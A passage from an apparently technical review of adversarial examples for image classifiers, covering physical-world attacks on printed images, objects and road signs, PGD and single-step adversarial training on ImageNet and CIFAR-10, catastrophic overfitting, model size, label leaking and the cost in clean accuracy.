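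However, a model can resist transferred attacks without being robust. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that just lowering the learning rate in training could improve resistance to transferred attacks by up to 64%. At ε = 8/255, networks with a less smooth loss were harder to fool with transferred examples but easier to fool through repeated queries. These networks still had adversarial examples, but the transferred perturbations pointed in the wrong direction, much as the 2016 model's own gradients did.

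### Printing and photographing the examples

Photographing an adversarial example poses a similar problem, because the example has to work after a change that the attacker did not include in the calculation. In the photograph study, Kurakin and his co-authors photographed the printed pages with a hand-held phone roughly facing the paper, in normal indoor light. Codes in the corners of each page let a program straighten the photograph and cut out the individual pictures.

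Kurakin and colleagues defined a destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that the camera undoes:

d = (images right when clean, wrong after the attack, right again in the photograph) / (images right when clean, wrong after the attack)

They used 102 randomly chosen images for each combination of attack and budget. At ε = 16 the results were:

| Attack | Accuracy before printing | Accuracy in photographs | Clean images in photographs | Destruction rate |
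|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

Photographing the images barely changed FGSM's success rate. Some images that had fooled the classifier no longer did, about as many others began to, and nearly two-thirds of the photographs still fooled it. The least-likely-class attack, which had been almost perfect on the digital images, lost most of its effect. The classifier's accuracy on its photographs was only 11 percentage points lower than on photographs of clean images. Each accuracy is based on about 100 images and could be off by nearly 10 points, but the differences between the two attacks are far larger than that.

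Smaller perturbations survived less often. At ε = 2, the camera destroyed 61.1% of the FGSM attacks, 71.7% of the BIM attacks and 82.1% of the least-likely-class attacks. The evidence that many examples survive being photographed is therefore strongest for single-step attacks with perturbations near the maximum size.

The attacks rank in the same order as in the transfer test between two networks, and the team gave a similar reason, that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns. This is supported by a further experiment, in which the researchers selected images on which the digital attack succeeded and the classifier was at least 80% confident in its answer. The destruction rate fell to 5.1% for FGSM, as expected when picking the best attacks, but rose to 60.0% for BIM and 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. The iterative examples that were most convincing on a computer were therefore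 more likely to fail once printed.

Simulated changes to 1,000 images helped show how photographing an image affects attacks. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of FGSM and BIM attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of iterative attacks.

In these measurements the attacker knew the classifier's weights. The team also tested printed examples on a phone app that ran a different model, and the app mislabelled a washing machine. This showed that a physical black-box attack was possible, but the team gave no success rate.

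### Objects, road signs and vehicles

Kurakin and colleagues expected attacks designed with the camera in mind to do better, and called their own results a lower bound. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) confirmed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They averaged gradients over simulated angles, distances and lighting, then 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting pattern on its shell. The same averaging technique later broke Xie's randomization defense. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints and a turtle in only 2. The attack penalized visible changes instead of capping them at a fixed budget, so no value of ε applies. The turtle confirms that physical adversarial examples exist and extends the result from flat pages seen from the front to a solid object seen from many angles. It doesn't show whether examples survive being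 photographed when they weren't optimized for it, because the turtle was.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues challenged the finding that adversarial images still fool networks after being photographed. They photographed perturbed stop signs from different distances and angles, as a moving car would see them, and networks classified most of the pictures correctly. Kurakin's team had kept the phone nearly square to the page, so the two results are compatible, but the 2016 rates at which attacks survived photography do not apply to a moving viewpoint.

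Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) answered with *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, in which black and white stickers designed for road conditions made a classifier misread a stop sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The stickers changed a small area by a large amount, so they don't fit a threat model that limits the change to every pixel. Lu's group replied that standard object detectors, which must find a sign in the whole scene before reading it, still recognized the stickered signs. Other researchers later designed physical attacks that fooled such detectors too. The dispute narrowed to which system the attacker had optimized against. Transfer between digital models depends on the same condition.

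Tests on commercial cars support the same conclusion. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular product, but overall success rates were much lower than academic tests had suggested. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they detect it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to prevent detection throughout the car's approach. Kurakin's experiment classified each photograph separately, without this kind of memory.

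## What later training experiments confirmed and overturned

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tried to fix the 2016 model's weakness by training on iterative adversarial examples instead of single-step ones. They saw no benefit, and the network's accuracy on clean images fell significantly. They suggested that resisting so many possible inputs might take much larger models. Later experiments made iterative training work on ImageNet, though model size only partly explained the success.

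### Training on PGD examples

In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that withstood strong white-box attacks. Their objective was the min-max problem that single-step training had approximated badly. To find the worst image within the budget, they used PGD, which takes the same steps as Kurakin's BIM but starts from a random point:

x₀ = x + u, with each value of u drawn at random between −ε and ε

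BIM always starts from the clean image, so a network can defeat it by distorting the loss around that one point.

On the invented one-pixel classifier, BIM with steps of 1 starts at a shift of 0, climbs to the small peak at −2 and gets stuck there, with a loss of 0.30 and the classifier still right. PGD also gets stuck if it starts below +2, but from higher starts it climbs to +16, where the loss is 2.90. About 44% of random starts are above +2, so training on PGD examples would soon penalize the network for the images it gets wrong.

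Kannan and colleagues credited the random start with making Madry's defense more successful than Kurakin's training on BIM examples. But Madry's group also worked with much smaller images and only ten classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random start.

### PGD training on ImageNet

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow were the first to try the method on ImageNet, using it as the baseline for ALP. They trained for about six days on 53 machines with one graphics processor each, including three spares. Each update used 50 machines and 1,600 images. The resulting Inception v3 kept 3.9% accuracy at ε = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the 2016 model. The gain from iterative training was far too small to make it a useful defense.

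The training method may have limited the network's robustness. Kannan's team trained on a mix of clean and adversarial images, as Kurakin had done in 2016, to preserve accuracy on clean images. In Mosbach's later experiments on Tiny ImageNet, networks trained only on adversarial images withstood the strongest attack clearly better than those trained on such a mix.

In December 2018, Cihang Xie's group got a much better result by combining PGD training with layers that smooth a network's internal features. They reported 42.6% accuracy at ε = 16 against a 2,000-step PGD attack. Iterative training could therefore produce substantial robustness at a perturbation size where Kurakin's team had found none.

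Most later ImageNet work uses ε = 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports what appears to be the highest accuracy at that ε, 71.0% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The network has about a billion parameters and is 83.9% accurate on clean images. To limit computation, the researchers first trained it with two-step attacks on web images shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, then much more briefly with three-step attacks on larger images. Training still took about 15 times as much computation as it did for the previous best model.

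More recent figures are lower. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported 60.0% at ε = 4/255 for a model trained on captioned web images but not on ImageNet's labels. The top ImageNet entry on the public leaderboard RobustBench scored 62.12% under AutoAttack when Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in *VanillaBench* (2026). That entry is an adversarially trained network with an operation added after training to remove small variations in its features. On CIFAR-10, a stronger attack listed by RobustBench lowered the same method's score from 75.28% to 73.10%, just below the 73.71% of the network without the added operation. The ImageNet figure may be too high for the same reason.

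These results at ε = 4 cannot be compared with the earlier ones at ε = 16, because the larger budget gives an attacker all the same options and many more. For a linear model, the largest possible change in the output is proportional to ε, so it would be four times as large at ε = 16 as at ε = 4. The 2016 model's accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack was five times as high at ε = 4 as at ε = 16.

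AutoAttack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, whereas Kannan's team aimed every ImageNet attack at a particular wrong class, which is harder. The 2024 network therefore faced smaller image changes but an easier goal for the attacker, and there is no simple way to convert one figure to the other.

### The return of single-step training

Because PGD training takes so much computation, researchers kept looking for a way to make training on single-step attacks sufficient. Tramèr and colleagues had tried training on their random-step attack, but on MNIST the network was only 18.0% accurate against PGD. PGD training kept accuracy at 93.2% in Kannan and colleagues' MNIST experiment, where pixels could change by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1.

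In 2020 Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter made a close variant of Tramèr's attack work by tuning the step sizes. Tramèr's attack leaves only part of the perturbation budget, ε, for the gradient step. Wong's group instead started from a random point anywhere within the budget, took a gradient step slightly longer than ε and clipped the result to stay within the budget, so the step could move most pixel values to the budget's edge.

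Single-step training can also work on ImageNet, at least with small perturbations. In one 2024 experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a medium-sized vision transformer with one-step PGD throughout. The model reached 50.6% accuracy under a 20-step attack at ε = 4/255, compared with 52.5% when the final stage of training used three-step attacks.

However, the method is unreliable. A network can suddenly lose almost all its accuracy against multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack used in training, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded this in a network trained on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training images.

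Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The 2016 model had almost the same mismatch between the two directions.

This is the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues had described, and Pan was able to watch a network arrive at it. Pan's measurements also change the explanation. On the path from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level and ended no lower, while the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. The loss should have fallen if training had found the degenerate solution because it scored better. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the collapse,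 and that the loss exerts almost no force to bring them back.

Other explanations focus on what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the training perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that the network learns to recognize. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features it had learned to share between classes. These accounts could be compatible with Pan's, since they describe the network's features and Pan describes the movement of its weights.

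*SORA* (2026) surveys earlier proposed remedies, including more random noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and penalties on unusual adversarial examples. Pan's remedy uses a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. After each epoch, it measures accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD and replaces the current weights with the average if accuracy has dropped too far.

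The method's training loss includes a logit-pairing penalty like ALP's. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none collapsed with them. The final networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method scored 0.25 points higher than a multi-step reference with about half the computation. Resetting did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average drifts too. The largest dataset in Pan's comparison was Tiny ImageNet.

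### Model size

The suggestion that larger models would help rested on a 2016 experiment. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio varied the number of filters in each layer of Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number, and trained each size with and without adversarial examples. They divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, so a ratio of 1 would mean the attack had no effect.

Among ordinary networks, a mid-sized one did best. Among adversarially trained ones, the ratio for single-step attacks rose steadily with size and approached 1 at twice the normal size. For iterative attacks, the ratio also tended to rise with size but never came close to 1. The single-step figures are weak evidence of robustness because gradient masking can also raise them.

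Training with strong attacks has since confirmed the general trend that larger networks are more robust. Wang and colleagues list two pairs of networks that other researchers trained on ImageNet with three-step attacks. Under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, the larger Swin transformer had 59.6% accuracy and the smaller one 56.2%. The larger ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had 58.5% and the smaller one 55.8%.

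Their own experiments found a limit. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 4/255 for vision transformers of three sizes, with the 2016 ratio calculated from their figures:

| Network | Training images | Clean images | Under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet | 73.4% | 53.0% | 0.72 |
| Large | ImageNet | 75.0% | 55.0% | 0.73 |
| Huge | ImageNet | 76.7% | 54.8% | 0.71 |
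| Large | ImageNet and ImageNet-21K | 77.2% | 58.3% | 0.76 |
| Huge | ImageNet and ImageNet-21K | 79.0% | 60.5% | 0.77 |
| Huge | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | 83.3% | 68.2% | 0.82 |

On ImageNet alone, moving from the large to the huge network added nothing. When the team added about 13 million labelled images from ImageNet-21K, the huge network gained 2.2 points over the large one. The best result used more than a billion captioned images from the web. The networks with extra data also trained for longer, but the team measured the two effects separately for the large network. Adding images without longer training raised its accuracy under attack from 55.0% to 56.1%, and longer training then raised it to 58.3%.

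Larger models gain more from adversarial training if they have enough data. Kurakin's team kept the dataset fixed, so they could not have seen that the gain depends on data. They also made their guess about much larger models for ε = 16, and a billion-parameter model's ratio of 0.82 at ε = 4 is little help in estimating how large a network would have to be at ε = 16.

### Label leaking

In 2016, Kurakin's team observed an effect called label leaking. A network they trained on FGSM examples classified 87.0% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 16 but only 76.6% of clean images, even though an attack should not make a classifier more accurate.

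FGSM calculates its perturbation from the correct label in a single step, which produces a simple pattern. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio concluded that the network had learned to infer the label from that pattern. Step-LL does not use the correct label, and a network trained and tested with it scored 72.0% under attack and 77.3% on clean images. They also found label leaking in the older MNIST network that Goodfellow had trained on FGSM examples, but it affected only 79 of 10,000 test images, too few to have been noticed earlier.

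The team reported that label leaking disappears with iterative attacks, probably because those attacks' perturbations vary more. Later results are consistent with this, although none measures label leaking directly. All the networks Wang and colleagues tested were at least 12 points less accurate under iterative attack than on clean images, the opposite of what leaking produces. Attacks such as PGD have returned to using the correct label, so the 2016 advice against using it now matters mainly for single-step training and testing.

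Label leaking may still be present there in another form. After the collapse Pan recorded, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, above the 80% the network had just reached on clean images. Pan attributes this to gradient masking and did not test for leaking, but the two could occur together. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2025 method that tries to prevent catastrophic overfitting by eliminating label information, which suggests that other researchers suspect a connection between leaking and overfitting.

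### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the 2016 model's clean accuracy by only 0.8 points, and by 0.6 in a version with two extra blocks of layers. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio recommended the method partly because this loss was small. The loss was no longer small when later experiments trained models against strong attacks. Their own failed attempt at iterative training had already suggested this, since it significantly reduced clean accuracy.

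Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models from RobustBench with undefended networks of the same architecture. At ε = 4/255, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images. The differences ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. For some of the undefended networks, Bunzel used the original published weights although better-trained versions exist, so the average may understate the loss. At ε = 16 on Tiny ImageNet, Mosbach's half-adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points, and fully adversarial training lowered it by 11.8.

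Pan's collapsing network suggests why the 2016 model lost so little clean accuracy. Clean accuracy in Pan's network rose by seven points just as its robustness disappeared. Once a network has learned to weaken the training attack, it no longer has to classify difficult images, so it need not lose much accuracy on easy ones.

Some researchers argue that, with enough data, a model can become robust without losing accuracy on clean images. In the 2025 work on captioned images, Wang and colleagues say their model's robustness came at "little-to-no cost" on clean data, where it scored 74.8%, compared with 76.6% for an undefended model from OpenAI. But the undefended model was smaller and was trained on 400 million captioned images, while the robust one was trained on more than a billion, so the comparison understates the loss.

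More data and better training have clearly raised the accuracy of robust ImageNet models on clean images. Those in Bunzel's survey averaged 62.6% in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024. The billion-parameter network reached 83.9%, which is higher than the 78.4% of Kurakin's undefended Inception v3 but lower than the 91.0% of the best undefended model in the survey.
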